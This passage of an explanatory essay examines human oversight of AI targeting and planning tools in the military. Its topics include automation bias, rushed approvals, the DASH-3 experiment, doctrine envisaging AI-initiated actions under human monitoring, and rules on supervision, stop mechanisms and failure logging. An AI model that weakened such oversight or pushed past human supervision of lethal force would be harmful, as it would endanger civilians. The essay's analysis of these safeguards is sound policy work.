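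Longer reviews quickly use up the time available. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each of 50 targets would need nearly 17 hours, compared with less than 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, the speed reported for some approvals in Gaza.

People's freedom to reject an AI's recommendation depends on what happens to them if they turn out to be wrong. Hay argues that a commander who overrules an AI and makes a mistake may look reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. An organisation that investigates only rejected recommendations would strengthen this incentive to defer. The organisation could weaken it by also reviewing a sample of approvals and by judging decisions on what the officer could have known at the time.

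Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security and can even cause accidents by adding to the load on people under stress. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely.

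The example shows that human control is not always safer, but a catapult launch is unusually well suited to automation. Engineers can test it repeatedly under known conditions, and no enemy is trying to disguise the aircraft carrier. Identifying a target has neither advantage. So a person should have a role she can actually perform, which might mean deciding a few ambiguous cases with enough time and evidence rather than approving hundreds at speed.

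### From experiments to fielded systems

The experiments mostly leave out the conditions under which people use systems such as Maven. Participants usually received one recommendation about one picture. An officer may receive a target that software has identified by combining many sources, and then check it against an intelligence report that was one of those sources. If the report is wrong, the software may have repeated its error, so their agreement is not evidence that the target is correct.

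Experience with a system could make people better at using it or more complacent. Most participants made no more than a few dozen decisions, while operators may use the same system for months. Operators will learn from that experience only if they find out when the system was wrong, and feedback on a strike is slower and less certain than feedback in the fact-checking experiment. Participants in that experiment saw the right answer after every statement, and their accuracy still improved little with practice.

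Commanders' demand for targets may matter more than task difficulty or stakes. An unnamed former senior military official told Defense One that after two weeks of war, forces are working through their prepared target list and commanders are asking for more. This is one person's account, but no experiment in this field has reproduced the pressure it describes. Under that pressure, people may accept targets they would have questioned in a laboratory, whether an AI or a colleague suggested them.

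Shereshevsky warns that faster target production could increase destruction even if every target is lawful and correct. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. He and Yuval Shany call this restraint, and fear that AI will erode it. One remedy they discuss is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. This rule would not depend on how well each officer resisted the machine's advice, but states would have to agree on the limit, and an enemy might respond by placing more forces among civilians.

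Reporting from 2026 confirms much about policy but little about how people use these systems. Bloomberg reviewed a revised US doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April without public announcement. Its story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the doctrine describes current practice as humans initiating actions and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the new edition has a chapter covering AI. A Pentagon official said its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

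The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to a Russian-language Mail.ru summary of Bloomberg's story. The shift from initiating attacks to monitoring them matters because an operator who must interrupt an attack can fail simply by not noticing the need to step in.

Other claims are less certain. Defense One found scant evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users, though some monitoring may exist. It also reported that an official at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worried that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time. NDTV mentioned a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but did not say that AI played any part. None of these reports shows how often officers reject an AI's recommendations.

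In the autumn of 2025, the US Air Force's DASH-3 experiment compared AI tools from six companies with military personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom on demanding planning problems, such as an airstrike or the protection of a drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

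These figures come from the Air Force and describe the best of the six tools. Its developers had prepared all the data in the briefing package for the software to use. The human planners worked on unfamiliar problems under deliberate time pressure, using unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing plans is only one of 13 steps in producing an order. Other recent Air Force tests found subtle errors in AI plans.

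The comparison also measured people against machines, so it didn't test how planners use a machine's plan, which is what matters for a team. If the best tool's results held up in real operations, planners working on unfamiliar problems should usually start from its proposals. They would still need to catch the three bad plans in every hundred, and people who struggle to produce a viable plan may also struggle to recognise one that isn't viable. A useful next experiment would give planners the tool's output with some flawed plans mixed in and count how many of those they catch.

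Hay wants the Army to run similar experiments at its combat training centres, varying fatigue, stress, tempo and how the AI displays its advice. These would include commanders, fatigue and competing demands, which online surveys can't reproduce, though they would still not be combat.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so software that only recommends a convoy route or a target may fall outside it. Its central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

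That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kahn defends the approach because it covers many kinds of system and leaves humans responsible even when a weapon is autonomous. This flexibility fits the evidence, since the right amount of human involvement varies with the case. But an officer can't tell from the phrase whether 20 seconds is enough time to approve a strike.

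The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. As of early October, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

Congress may also define the standard in law. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill also urges the department to use these technologies as much as it can.

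The records and the repository are probably the most useful parts of the draft for controlling deference, because they could show where a system fails. Supervision and a stop button work only if someone notices a failure in time. The draft also requires tests in realistic conditions against enemies that adapt, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office responsible for testing.

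The Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches and seizures. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive requires human oversight of high-impact uses of AI, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive the directive's requirements, including its bans, where the law and government-wide policy allow. Even without a waiver, an officer who glances at an AI match and agrees with it could claim that the match wasn't the sole basis for an arrest.

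Kahn writes that two international texts refer to automation bias. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023. The other is the working draft of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. States revise that draft as they negotiate, so it may have changed since Kahn wrote in November 2025. It has no legal force unless they adopt it.
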